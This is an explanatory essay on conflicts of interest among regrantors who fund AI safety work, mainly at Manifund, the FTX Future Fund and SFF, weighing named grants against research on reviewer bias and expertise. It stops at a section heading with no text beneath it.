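# Conflicts of interest and accountability among AI safety regrantors

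## How regranting works and whose money it is

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to another person, called a regrantor, who chooses the grants. A third party, the host, holds the money, checks each choice and makes the payment. Donors who fund AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, have used this model since at least 2022. Most of their regrantors work in the field. They often know the people they could fund as friends, colleagues or collaborators, and they decide almost alone. Conflicts of interest and accountability for bad grants therefore differ from those at a foundation with a staff and a board.

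Regrantors give small sums by the standards of the field. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest AI safety funder, gave $409 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Regrantors at Manifund, an online grant platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, gave about $2 million that year. Their money matters mainly because it tends to reach projects early, sometimes before any other funder has heard of them.

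### One grant from start to finish

In February 2026 Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group working on how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. It is the largest grant of the 2025 cycle listed on *Where regrantors give*, the public dashboard for Manifund's program.

The money comes from donors, who can support the program as a whole and let Manifund divide the budget, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new regrantor. Manifund asks large donors for a further 5% toward its own costs. Regrantors, rather than donors, then choose the grants. A donor who dislikes the results can give less next time.

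Nanda wrote on the site that he had asked Forethought to apply. He could also have written the proposal himself. Manifold for Charity, the charity behind Manifund, lets regrantors write proposals on a recipient's behalf under its *Process for selecting grantees*. He didn't need anyone's agreement to give $200,000. Four other regrantors added a total of $165,000 from their separate budgets, and none of them could have blocked his grant.

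The grantee then signs an agreement to spend the money on charitable purposes, to stay out of election campaigns and, in almost all cases, not to lobby. Manifund reviews the grant for legality, public benefit and fit with its mission before releasing the money. This review is the only point at which someone other than the regrantor or the grantee can stop the grant. Manifund can veto any grant for any reason and applies a stricter bar to projects in which the regrantor is involved, but it expects to defer often to the regrantor's judgment ("strongly", in an older version of the rules). In practice, Manifund has usually read the proposal and searched briefly online. For grants of roughly $10,000 or more, it has also treated the regrantor's backing as further evidence that the project is genuine.

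Under regranting, one regrantor can fund a proposal that nine others dislike. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made AI safety grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, decided by committee. Fund managers scored each proposal and the fund paid for those whose average score cleared a threshold, so a manager who favored a proposal needed support from colleagues.

### Three programs

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund built on the fortune of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the model widely known. In its launch announcement in early 2022, the fund invited 21 regrantors and offered them budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars that would expire after six months. By April it had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000, and over 60 "grant recommenders" who could propose grants but had no budget. Staff screened each grant for possible harms, conflicts of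 interest and effects on the community, typically within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, including whether it later chose to fund the projects they had seeded. It kept the regrantors' names private.

It is unclear how much the FTX Future Fund's regrantors gave away. The fund set aside more than $100 million for the program, and Manifund later wrote that it distributed about $100 million in six months. But by mid-June 2022, about halfway through, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. To reach $100 million, they would have had to spend more than twice as much in the second half as in the first, so Manifund's figure may be the budget rather than the amount spent. Most of the $31 million went to a few large grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million, while 110 grants under $50,000 came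 to about $2 million. AI projects received $11 million of the total. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund ended with it.

Manifund started its own program in 2023 with about $2 million, of which one anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million. Its 14 regrantors had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. The donor nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets, and Manifund's team chose those with $50,000, including two team members. The regrantors were volunteers, and Manifund published their names, their grants and the reasons for those grants. It has run the program every year since. By mid-2026, its dashboard showed 331 grants from 22 regrantors to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million.

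Manifund reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. The dashboard's 2025 cycle, which runs into June 2026, contains 146 grants. They range from $50 to Nanda's $200,000 and average about $14,000. Here too, more than half the money, about $1.1 million, went to the eight best-funded projects.

Manifund's plans for 2026 depend on fundraising. With $2 million, it would repeat the 2025 program, giving 10 to 15 people $100,000 each to start. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. It has also invited people to join as self-funded regrantors if they have at least $50,000 to donate. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains this option. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund's funder bulletin listed no new cohort, but it did list the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 call for proposals. Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced regrantor and former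 hedge fund manager, has led it since April.

The third program, Speculation Grants, is the largest of those still running. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs it alongside the grant rounds it organizes for wealthy donors, above all Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The program handles requests that cannot wait for a round, and a grant can come through within a week. SFF (2025) reports about 40 "Speculators" with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start, all of it from Tallinn. Each Speculator's budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how far SFF plans to follow that person's suggestions. The suggestions do not bind SFF, and no money passes to the Speculator.

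A Speculation Grant is an advance on money an applicant might receive through SFF's slower procedure, the S-Process. In an S-Process round, several evaluators, called Recommenders, study the applicants. Each states how much every additional dollar to an applicant would be worth, since the first $100,000 might pay for a group's only engineer and the fifth $100,000 might change little. Software combines these valuations into a recommended sum for each applicant, and the donor decides whether to pay it. Any Speculation Grant the applicant already holds is subtracted from the payment. A group with a $50,000 Speculation Grant and a recommendation of $200,000 receives another $150,000. If the recommendation is $30,000, the group receives nothing more but keeps the $50,000. SFF also uses the round's results to raise or lower the Speculator's budget.

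Speculators' influence extends beyond their $20 million, because only a Speculation Grant guarantees an applicant a place in the round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The main round of 2026 had twelve Recommenders and a second donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and produced recommendations for 115 grants totaling $63.13 million.

The model is spreading. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026 and builds on S-Process technology, pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate through them. It also gives some invited "direct grantors" a budget to make immediate grants on their own authority, which is repaid from the next round. In November 2026, Nathan Young, an evaluator at Lightcone Commons, wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* of a sense that the freewheeling regranting of 2022 might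 be back.

### Who holds the budgets

When Manifund announced its first ten regrantors for 2025, it listed their affiliations. Nanda worked at Google DeepMind and Joel Becker at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Richard Ngo was an independent researcher. Earlier regrantors include Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Manifund mostly avoids people who already make grants for a living because it thinks they can find money for good projects anyway.

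Several regrantors had previously received grants themselves. Three Manifund regrantors gave Hobbhahn's Apollo Research $335,000 in 2023, and two years later he had his own regranting budget. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* names more than thirty people for 2026, not all of whom have agreed to serve, and has a category for founders and successful grantees. Manifund reasons that good founders recognize other good founders and know many promising people.

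The same names recur across programs. Eighteen of the 40 or so Speculators have let SFF publish their names. One is Oliver Habryka, who co-designed the Speculation Grants system, runs Lightcone Commons and appears on Manifund's wish list. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind Lightcone Commons, received $135,000 from four Manifund regrantors in the 2025 cycle. A regrantor who rejects an applicant may therefore be rejecting someone who will later evaluate the regrantor's own project, though none of this is evidence of favoritism.

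### Why donors use regrantors

The most obvious reason for regranting is speed. If necessary, Manifund can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a recommendation, which helps researchers who need computing time or a plane ticket right away.

Regrantors also know things that a foundation's staff do not. In October 2023 Becker learned that Rob Long, a specialist in whether AI systems could be conscious, was hesitating over whether to ask AI laboratories for help with his research. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund presents this story as one of its best results in a fundraising appeal, and nobody can know what Long would have done without the money. Still, an application form would probably have missed this kind of opportunity, since Long had not decided to ask anyone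 for anything.

Manifund uses cases like this to argue that a part-time regrantor's first grants may be better than the last grants a professional makes from a large budget. The part-time regrantor spends the first $100,000 on the best few opportunities in view, while the professional has already funded the obvious ones. Adding regrantors is also easier than hiring and managing staff. The argument depends on regrantors looking in different places, but Manifund's staff conceded in 2023 that their first cohort came overwhelmingly from the United States, particularly the San Francisco Bay Area.

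Regrantors are also willing to back projects that a committee would turn down. Suppose five people score a proposal out of five, and one gives it a 5 while the rest give it a 2. The average is 2.6 and the proposal fails. Donors who expect a few very successful grants to produce most of the value of their giving have reason to worry about this, because an unusual project may look weak to most people at first. But the four skeptics are sometimes right, and a regrantor can fund a bad project as easily as a good one.

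Regrantors do not always fund people whom large funders have overlooked. Manifund advises them to make small, fast grants to such people, yet Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure were among the top three recipients of the 2025 cycle. Hobbhahn gave Lightcone about half of his remaining budget, though he noted that it was not the kind of thing he had meant to fund. Lauren Mangla, another regrantor, gave it $50,000 because it had a harder time getting money from the usual funders. Her reason is an argument for regrantors' independence from other funders' tastes more than for their local knowledge.

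Regrantors are supposed to find good grants through people they know. This is the model's main advantage and also its main weakness, because those relationships could bias their judgment. Manifund encourages regrantors to ask "friends or colleagues for leads", and the Future Fund asked its regrantors to look for easy opportunities within their own networks. Young has heard that friend groups performed for regrantors in the FTX period, and heard at least one story of a regrantor who funded people they found attractive. These reports are second-hand and lack names or details, but when one regrantor decides alone, nothing in the process would prevent such behavior.

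The results of regrants arrive slowly. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new group studying how neural networks develop during training. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, the organization that Timaeus had joined. Manifund now cites that grant as proof of the program's worth, but it hands out new budgets every year and had already chosen its 2024 and 2025 regrantors before the grant was made.

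## What counts as a conflict of interest among regrantors

A regrantor has a conflict of interest when a private interest or tie could sway, or could reasonably seem to sway, a judgment they make on someone else's behalf. A conflict requires a duty to judge for another person, a private interest in the result, and a risk that the interest affects the judgment.

Regrantors have a duty to the donor whose money they give away. Manifund announced in 2023 that its regrantors would choose grants "based on the objectives of the original donor". People who give away their own savings have no such duty and may fund their friends. This distinction is getting harder to apply, because Manifund wants employees of AI laboratories to pay for part of their own regranting budgets in 2026. An employee who does so has no outside donor to answer to for that part, but the money has still gone to a charity, which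 must spend it for the public's benefit.

The private interest need not be financial. The conflict of interest policy of Case Western Reserve University (2026) also covers other personal and professional gains. Ryan Kidd, for example, is a Manifund regrantor and co-directs MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He wrote that the success of the projects he funds probably helps determine whether he stays a regrantor. He was funding an analysis of how much good AI safety organizations do, whose results could reflect well or badly on groups that he runs, advises or has supported.

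Deciding how much risk amounts to a conflict of interest takes judgment, and regrantors often judge their own cases. When Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which brings academics from other disciplines into AI safety, he declared no conflicts, although he wrote that he knew and respected its operations director. That seems right, because respect for someone's work is an opinion about the grantee, which is what the donor wants from a regrantor. When he paid for a weekend course run by AI Safety ANZ, an Australian and New Zealand group, he disclosed that he was its unpaid adviser, that it had recently invited him to speak and that he was an Australian citizen. The advisory role creates a conflict, but citizenship alone hardly does.

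A regrantor can have a conflict of interest without having behaved badly. Case Western Reserve University calls conflicts a routine part of university life and says they are not inherently negative. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines them as actual or perceived conflicts between a person's private interests and official responsibilities. Employees who fail to report a conflict may face consequences at work, but reporting too much never counts against them. A conflict exists before the regrantor makes any decision, so a regrantor who turns down a friend had one just as much as a regrantor who funds a friend. Misconduct requires a further act, such as hiding the friendship or making the grant because of it.

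The word "perceived" widens the definition considerably. A regrantor may be sure that a friendship did not affect a grant, but the donor cannot check.

An older policy, written when Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, used the same definition and sorted conflicts into two kinds. Situational conflicts come from a single event, such as a grantee paying for a staff member to attend a conference. Relational conflicts are ongoing, such as when a staff member's spouse is an executive at a grantee. The current policy drops this division and adds a section discouraging staff from joining grantees' boards. Regrantors mostly have relational conflicts, since they tend to find grants through people they already know and will keep meeting.

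### Bias, nepotism, self-dealing and disagreement

Bias is a slant in judgment, and it can occur without any private interest. A regrantor in San Francisco may overlook good researchers in Nairobi and gain nothing by it. A regrantor can also have a conflict of interest without being biased. In May 2026 Neel Nanda gave $19,000 to two researchers he had mentored at MATS, for two months' work each on a paper he had supervised. He wrote on Manifund that this was "an obvious conflict of interest", but that he would not profit financially and that he sets a higher bar for mentoring people than for funding them. His judgment may well have been sound, but he was assessing the value of a paper he had supervised, and supervisors usually share the credit for a good paper.

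Nepotism means favoring relatives or friends because of the relationship. A commenter came close to alleging it in 2023, after Manifund announced its first regrantors. The commenter wrote that a founder's partner had received $50,000 to give away despite having little experience, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Austin Chen, the founder, replied that he and Rachel Weinberg had recently married. He said he had hired her to work on the website after consulting the charity's board of advisors, and that they each had a $50,000 budget so they could test their own product by using it. He invited critics to judge her grants and her code.

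Chen clearly had a conflict of interest, since his team chose the regrantors who received the smaller budgets. Whether there was nepotism depends on why Weinberg received her budget, and the reason he gave would apply to any colleague building the site. But the consultation he described was about her job, and he didn't say whether the advisors had also considered her budget.

Self-dealing is a narrower kind of conflict of interest, in which the same person stands on both sides of a transaction and uses that position for private gain. The opportunity for it arises when regrantors make own-project grants, which go to organizations or projects that they run, work for, advise or take part in. Such grants don't necessarily break any rule or enrich anyone. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review of past grants for Manifund, Jesse Richardson discussed $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks gave to a publication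 of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of a regranting budget.

People can also disagree about a grant without having a conflict of interest. Adam Gleave, another regrantor, gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a group that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Richardson worried that SaferAI's leaders were too inexperienced for how fast it was growing. Gleave stood by the grant because few other groups had gained any influence over AI policy in the European Union. One of them may be wrong, but neither accused the other of having a private interest.

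### Which ties are strongest

Coefficient Giving asks staff who investigate grants to list family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, former employers, and professional mentors or mentees. It doesn't rank these relationships, whereas in 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund described treating closer relationships more strictly. A manager who had worked with an applicant mentioned it and usually still voted. If a manager lived with the applicant, the fund hesitated to rely on that manager's opinion and usually looked for another opinion. The managers expected that anyone with a past or current romantic relationship with the applicant would not vote.

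The table extends that order to regrantors' ties, ranking them by what the regrantor stands to gain or lose and by how hard it would be to say no.

| Tie to the grantee | What could sway the regrantor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Own salary or organization | Income, position, reputation | Hendrycks and his center's publication |
| Partner or family | Household income, the relationship itself | Chen and Weinberg, over a budget rather than a grant |
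| Employer | Pay and standing at work | Lauren Mangla, whose employer was working with Lightcone when she funded it |
| Housemate | Daily contact, peace at home | Chen and a former housemate |
| Close friend | Affection, the awkwardness of refusing | Friends whom regrantors ask for leads |
| Mentor or student | Credit for the student's success | Nanda and his two scholars |
| Past colleague | Loyalty, a shared reputation | Chen and the same former housemate, who had also worked with him |
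| Shared research program | Support for one's own approach | Marius Hobbhahn and tests of AI models |

The order is only approximate. A student from last winter may be a closer tie than a housemate from ten years ago, and an employer that only works with the grantee is a weaker tie than one that receives the grant. Several ties to the same grantee also suggest a closer relationship than any one of them would alone. When Chen recommended $1,500 for a project by Rachel Shu, he disclosed on Manifund that they had worked closely together and had shared a home for some time.

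Hostility toward an applicant counts as a conflict of interest too. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers also flagged personal conflicts with applicants, though the published explanations usually omitted them. A regrantor can hurt a rival by not making a grant, which is harder to detect than favoritism because refusals, unlike grants, usually aren't made public.

### The Apollo Research grants

In the summer of 2023, Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch gave the newly founded Apollo Research about $310,000 of the $335,000 it received from them that year. The initial sum was the program's largest grant up to then, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. Manifund's ledger shows that nearly all of it came in three donations, of $200,000, $100,000 and $9,999. Apollo later worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, which raises the question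 of whether regrantors from a laboratory had helped to fund the organization that would test its models.

Two of the three appear to have worked at Anthropic. Manifund's undated profiles list Hume in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and Hubinger as a safety researcher. Abramovitch's profile mentions a crypto fund but no AI laboratory. In his 2023 explanation, Hume wrote that Apollo's founders had contributed significantly to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. He had also met two of the founders, Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, and trusted them to do a good job. Readers of the announcement could therefore see that his employer had already benefited from the founders' research.

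Hume had a weak conflict of interest through his employer, Anthropic. Anthropic could expect to benefit if someone else funded more of this research, but so could any other laboratory that read Apollo's papers, and there is no sign that Hume's pay depended on the grant.

Apollo's testing of AI models raises a more serious concern. By the end of 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was evaluating models for leading AI companies before release and advising them on their safety frameworks. A bad result can delay a product or embarrass its maker, so a laboratory's employees have an interest in who does the testing and how strict they are. An employee might prefer a lenient tester, and a tester might go easy on the employer of an early supporter. The 2023 announcement doesn't suggest that Apollo had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, but Apollo was raising money partly to evaluate AI models, so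 the possibility was foreseeable. In 2023 this was a potential conflict for both Hume and Hubinger.

The regrantors' $310,000 was also only about an eighth of Apollo's early funding, and it came from Manifund's donors rather than from Anthropic. Apollo said at the time, on Manifund's *Apollo Research* page, that it had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 in Speculation Grants and less than $200,000 from others. Apollo's later work with Anthropic probably gives it more reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic than a grant from two Anthropic employees did.

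Hubinger had a more direct tie. He had mentored Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, in the winter of 2022–23, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* page. Coefficient Giving would have required an employee to report this relationship whether or not Apollo ever tested a model for Anthropic. The mentorship is a conflict by any of the definitions above, though it also meant Hubinger had seen Hobbhahn work.

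There is no evidence that these ties changed the outcome. Larger funders had already decided to support Apollo. Abramovitch, whose profile lists no comparable tie, also joined the grant, but his support is not a fully independent check because Manifund coordinated the grant among all three regrantors.

### Grantees who become regrantors

Besides Hobbhahn, at least two of the first ten regrantors that Manifund announced for 2025 had received money through the program, either personally or through their organizations. Lisa Thiergart had shared a $30,000 grant from Abramovitch and Hubinger for research on steering AI models. Epoch AI, where Tamay Besiroglu worked, had received $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner.

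A past grant gives a regrantor a conflict of interest only when the benefactor, or someone close to the benefactor, needs money. The regrantor may then feel grateful or hope for another grant. Gratitude for a grant two years ago is probably a weak influence, but an organization that expects to raise money again next year has a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with potential funders.

The public record shows no direct repayment in these cases. Hobbhahn has given $87,500 to ten projects since 2025, and judging by their titles, none appears to belong to Hubinger, Hume or Abramovitch. Neither Thiergart nor Besiroglu appears in Manifund's published list of grants for the 2025 cycle. Indirect ties are harder to rule out. Apollo's early funding included Speculation Grants, and more than half of the Speculators are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether Hobbhahn has since funded someone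 who backed him.

Regrantors who serve at the same time can have similar interests. In May 2025, Chen, Kidd and Nanda each gave $5,000 to the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop. Thomas Larsen, a member of that team, had a regranting budget in the same cycle. Each regrantor might one day want the others' support, but this was at most a potential conflict, because the sums were small and the dashboard shows Larsen giving to other groups.

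### Funding one's own research approach

Hobbhahn says openly that he wants to fund evaluations, which test what AI models can do or tend to do, and research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Apollo works on both. Judging by their titles, seven of the ten projects he funded are in these areas, and they received a little over half of his money. The rest went to Lightcone, documentary films about AI risk and a program for journalists who cover AI.

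Funding research that follows one's own approach is arguably a conflict of interest. Researchers build careers on particular approaches, and when more people adopt an approach, its pioneers tend to gain citations, employees and influence over what the field does next. Evaluation companies may also benefit from better public software for evaluations, which Hobbhahn has funded. A donor who wants the best AI safety research of any kind could lose out if every regrantor funded more of their own kind.

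Donors use regrantors because they want expert opinions about which research is promising, and experts usually work on what they think is promising. Hubinger wrote on Manifund's page for *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* that his ideal agenda for a new research organization would look much like Apollo's. If this kind of agreement counted as a private interest, every regrantor with views about the field would have a conflict.

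Sharing a research program with a grantee creates a conflict only when the regrantor stands to gain something beyond seeing a favored idea succeed. If Hobbhahn funds strangers who test models for deception, his belief that such tests matter does not create a conflict. There would be one if Apollo planned to sell a product built on their work, or if the grantees were developing his own unpublished idea and he expected to share the credit. Nanda's grant to the two researchers he supervised is closer to being a conflict than most of Hobbhahn's grants.

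Donors may still object to a regrantor who funds only one approach. Hobbhahn published his priorities on his Manifund profile, so a donor who reads them and then adds to Hobbhahn's budget has little reason to complain. But a donor who supports the whole program and lets Manifund divide the money could end up with a narrow portfolio if most regrantors favored the same approach, even if none of them had a conflict of interest.

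## Whether personal ties make grants better or worse

The argument for letting regrantors fund people they know is that personal knowledge can make up for a missing track record. A new research group has no results or financial accounts to review, but someone who has worked with its founder may know whether that person finishes projects, listens to criticism and handles money honestly. If donors stopped regrantors from funding anyone they knew, this might rule out many of the grants that regranting is supposed to find.

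Personal ties can also make grants worse. A regrantor who likes someone may overrate that person's project or find it awkward to say no, and may never hear of an equally good researcher who moves in different circles. But ties can give regrantors useful knowledge too, so the dispute is about which effect is larger for different ties and applicants.

### Joel Becker and Rob Long

Becker's $7,200 grant to Long is a good test of the argument because Becker wrote down how he found it. He disclosed on the page for Long's *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood* that the two had shared a home for a couple of months in early 2023. That year he heard Long explain why he was reluctant to ask AI laboratories for access to their most advanced models. Long said that he was busy, that the request might annoy people, and that a similar one had more or less failed a couple of months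 earlier.

Becker thought this was preposterous. He estimated that Long was spending about 20 hours a week on media requests, job hunting and funding applications. That came to 100 hours over five weeks, which Becker rounded up to 120 and paid for at $60 an hour so that Long could spend the time on research instead.

The story supports the claim that friends hear of opportunities that strangers miss, since a regrantor who didn't know Long could not have learned that he was hesitating. It gives weaker support to the claim that only friends can judge ability. Long had a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, had led a research group on digital minds at the Future of Humanity Institute, and had just released a report on AI consciousness. The Center for AI Safety's public profile of him, *Robert Long*, lists published work on language models. Any regrantor could have learned most of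 this in ten minutes.

The tie therefore helped Becker find the grant opportunity. Another regrantor who knew about Long's hesitation could probably have judged the grant just as well. Becker called himself "extremely out-of-my-depth" on the subject and wrote that he was relying strongly on Long to be a reasonable expert. His trust may have been justified, but sharing a home with someone could also sway that kind of judgment.

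Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch" and said he had used the time it gave him to finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether AI systems' reports about themselves can help establish their moral status. Long and Perez were already writing the paper when Becker made the grant, and Becker had doubted that Long needed the money "in some sense", so the grant probably just sped the paper up.

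Becker's other grants depended less on people he knew. He made eight grants from his first budget, worth about $51,000. He had expected his unusually large professional network to be his main advantage, but later wrote that it was largely unimportant. Only the Long grant came from private knowledge. One other, $10,000 for Greg Sadler's organization, came from asking contacts for recommendations, and the contact who suggested Sadler had already funded him once. Becker guessed that he had met too few people in person that year, and that his contacts did not think of a $50,000 budget when they had a large idea. A regrantor with a busier social life might have had a different experience.

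An early project can also have more of a public record than the argument assumes. Becker and Evan Hubinger gave $38,000 to ChinaTalk, which covers China and AI. According to Manifund, it was then a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year and had never had outside funding. Anyone could still read what it published. Personal knowledge is most useful when neither the person nor the project has a public record.

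### What outsiders lose

When Manifund announced its first regrantors in 2023, a commenter objected that people with similar networks would find similar projects, and had the impression that none of the regrantors came from Africa or Latin America. One regrantor replied that they lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect on what I choose to fund". The reply corrected the commenter's impression but arguably strengthened the objection, since it implies that whom regrantors know affects their grants more than where they live.

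A member of Manifund's team agreed that people without good connections in the San Francisco Bay Area found it much harder to get funding. Even Britain, the other center of the community, had few regrantors, because the team lived in San Francisco and knew more people there. Another commenter defended the team, saying that almost everyone who starts a project recruits through people they know and that a blinded application process would have its own drawbacks.

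Outsiders can post a proposal on Manifund for any regrantor to read. But after his first budget, Becker guessed that regrantors had found most of their funded projects elsewhere. If he was right, outsiders' proposals were competing with projects that regrantors already knew about and had perhaps encouraged.

Evaluators on a panel can favor insiders too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer, was a Recommender in a 2021 S-Process round that allocated $9.6 million. He afterwards listed ten things that would bring an applicant more money. One was to "associate with insiders without generating clear conflicts of interest". He was describing how the process worked, and he disliked much of it.

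His explanation does not require anyone to be corrupt. People who knew insiders heard about the fund and learned what its evaluators wanted. The Recommenders had too little time to study every applicant, so they relied on impressions that they, or people they trusted, already had. They were also more comfortable with applicants who seemed to belong to the community. An applicant whose ties to a Recommender were close enough to create a conflict of interest lost some of this advantage, because that Recommender could not fund them.

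A part-time regrantor is likely to save time by relying on personal ties. Suppose a friend's project and a stranger's look equally good, but checking the stranger would take ten hours and checking the friend would take one. Funding the friend is a sensible use of the regrantor's time, and a stranger's project has to look noticeably better to justify the extra work. If every regrantor reasons this way, applicants without connections will be passed over repeatedly, even if no regrantor is trying to do a friend a favor.

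There is less evidence that personal ties make it hard to turn applicants down. Becker had worried that having a budget would change how people treated him, but he noticed only a little of this and felt able to control it. However, his budget was small, and people who befriend a regrantor for money have good reason to hide their motive.

### Telling knowledge from favor

Evaluators who fund people they know may be doing them favors, or they may know which of them are good. The economist Danielle Li found a way to separate these explanations, using biomedical research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), a draft of an article she later published, analyzed 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for R01 grants, the main NIH grants for laboratories, which averaged $1.7 million. Committees of about 30 scientists scored the applications.

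Li counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. To separate the two, Li compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of close reviewers who were permanent committee members. Permanent members, who serve for four years, had scientific records similar to those of temporary members, but they assessed more applications and had more influence. As far as Li could tell, the quality of an application was unrelated to whether its close reviewers were permanent or temporary.

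Li also had to measure the quality of rejected projects. R01 applicants often describe research they have nearly finished, so they tend to publish it even if NIH turns them down. She matched each application to papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, and counted the citations those papers later received. Funded and unfunded applications with the same score did equally well on this measure, which suggests that the grant money was not inflating it.

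In simplified form, she then estimated this equation:

chance of funding = a + b × closeness + c × quality + d × (closeness × quality)

A positive *b* means close applicants do better whatever their quality, which Li interprets as favor. A positive *d* means reviewers are better at telling good projects from bad ones when the applicants are close to them, which indicates knowledge. Suppose a committee funds 30% of strangers' strong applications and 10% of their weak ones. Favor alone might raise those figures to 35% and 15% for close applicants. Knowledge alone might change them to 38% and 5%, so a weak applicant would do better with a committee of strangers.

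Li found that reviewers favored applicants close to them but were also better at judging their quality. Each additional permanent reviewer who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. Favor accounted for roughly 0.5 points, the same gain as from a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But the relationship between quality and funding was over 50% stronger for applicants close to at least one permanent member. When Li simulated the decisions without either effect, the quality of the funded research fell by 2% to 3%. In the published article, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

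*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) mentions an earlier blinded experiment, which found that reviewers were harsher when their own work was closer to the applicant's. This may be because specialists notice flaws that others miss, or because they see the applicant as a rival.

Li's result applies to only some of the ties that regrantors have. NIH barred reviewers from judging their co-authors, colleagues, advisers and former students, so she was measuring the effect of working in the same field rather than of friendship. Her findings are a fairly good reason to let Marius Hobbhahn choose among researchers who test models for deception, but they are little evidence on whether a regrantor should fund a housemate.

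### Advisers and acquaintances in Spain

Better evidence on personal ties comes from Spanish universities. From 2002 to 2006, candidates for associate and full professorships at public universities first had to pass a national competition judged by a committee of seven. Officials chose the members by lottery, so chance determined whether a candidate faced someone they knew. Members were supposed to withdraw if they had a close personal connection to a candidate, but they seldom did. Of 832 professors drawn to judge their own doctoral students, 22 withdrew.

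*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) examined almost 32,000 applications under this system. A candidate's chance of promotion rose by 78% if the committee happened to include their doctoral adviser or a co-author. It rose by 35% if the committee included a colleague from the same university, and by 19% if it included a weaker tie, such as a professor who had sat on their thesis committee. There were about ten candidates for each position, so an adviser on the committee would have raised a typical candidate's chance from about 10% to 18%.

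Zinovyeva and Bagues then looked at what the successful candidates published over the next five years. Those with a weak tie to the committee published more than others who were promoted, which suggests that their acquaintances had recognized real ability. Those promoted by a committee that included their adviser, a co-author or a colleague had weaker research records before and after the decision. In the published version, *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015), they concluded that for these close ties, bias outweighed any benefit from evaluators knowing more about the candidate.

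Close colleagues might have valued something that publication counts miss, such as a willingness to help others. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubted that this could explain such a large advantage, because eligible evaluators had said in a survey that publications mattered most. This explanation is more plausible in AI safety, where a good grant might pay for software, a training program or advice to a government. A regrantor who knows the grantee may see value that a publication record would not show.

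Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, reanalyzed the Spanish data without using anything that happened after the promotions. They reasoned that a committee with private knowledge of a candidate will sometimes reject a good résumé or accept a poor one. To an outsider who sees only the résumés, its decisions about people it knows will look more random. Favor has a different effect: it lowers the bar for everyone with a tie, while a better résumé helps as much as before. They found the following:

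| Tie to the committee | Candidates for associate professor | Candidates for full professor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Knowledge; no favor detected | Favor; no knowledge detected |
| Strong | Both, with favor the larger | Favor; no knowledge detected |

The method depends on assumptions about how favors vary. If committee members gave the most help to friends with the weakest résumés, résumés would also predict their decisions less well, and some of the favoritism would look like knowledge. Still, the results fit what Zinovyeva and Bagues found by following candidates' later publications.

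The Spanish results support part of the argument for ties, because ties carried useful information among candidates for associate professor, who had shorter records. A regrantor's opinion is probably most valuable when the applicant is new to the field and only an acquaintance. It adds least, and deserves the most suspicion, when the applicant is a close associate with a long public record.

Neel Nanda's $19,000 grant to two researchers he had mentored falls between these cases. He knew their work far better than a stranger would, and they were early in their careers. But his position was much like that of a Spanish adviser judging a former student, and among those advisers favoritism outweighed better knowledge even when the candidates were junior. That is a reason to want a second opinion on such grants, though an average across Spanish committees cannot show whether this one was a mistake.

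### One decider instead of a panel

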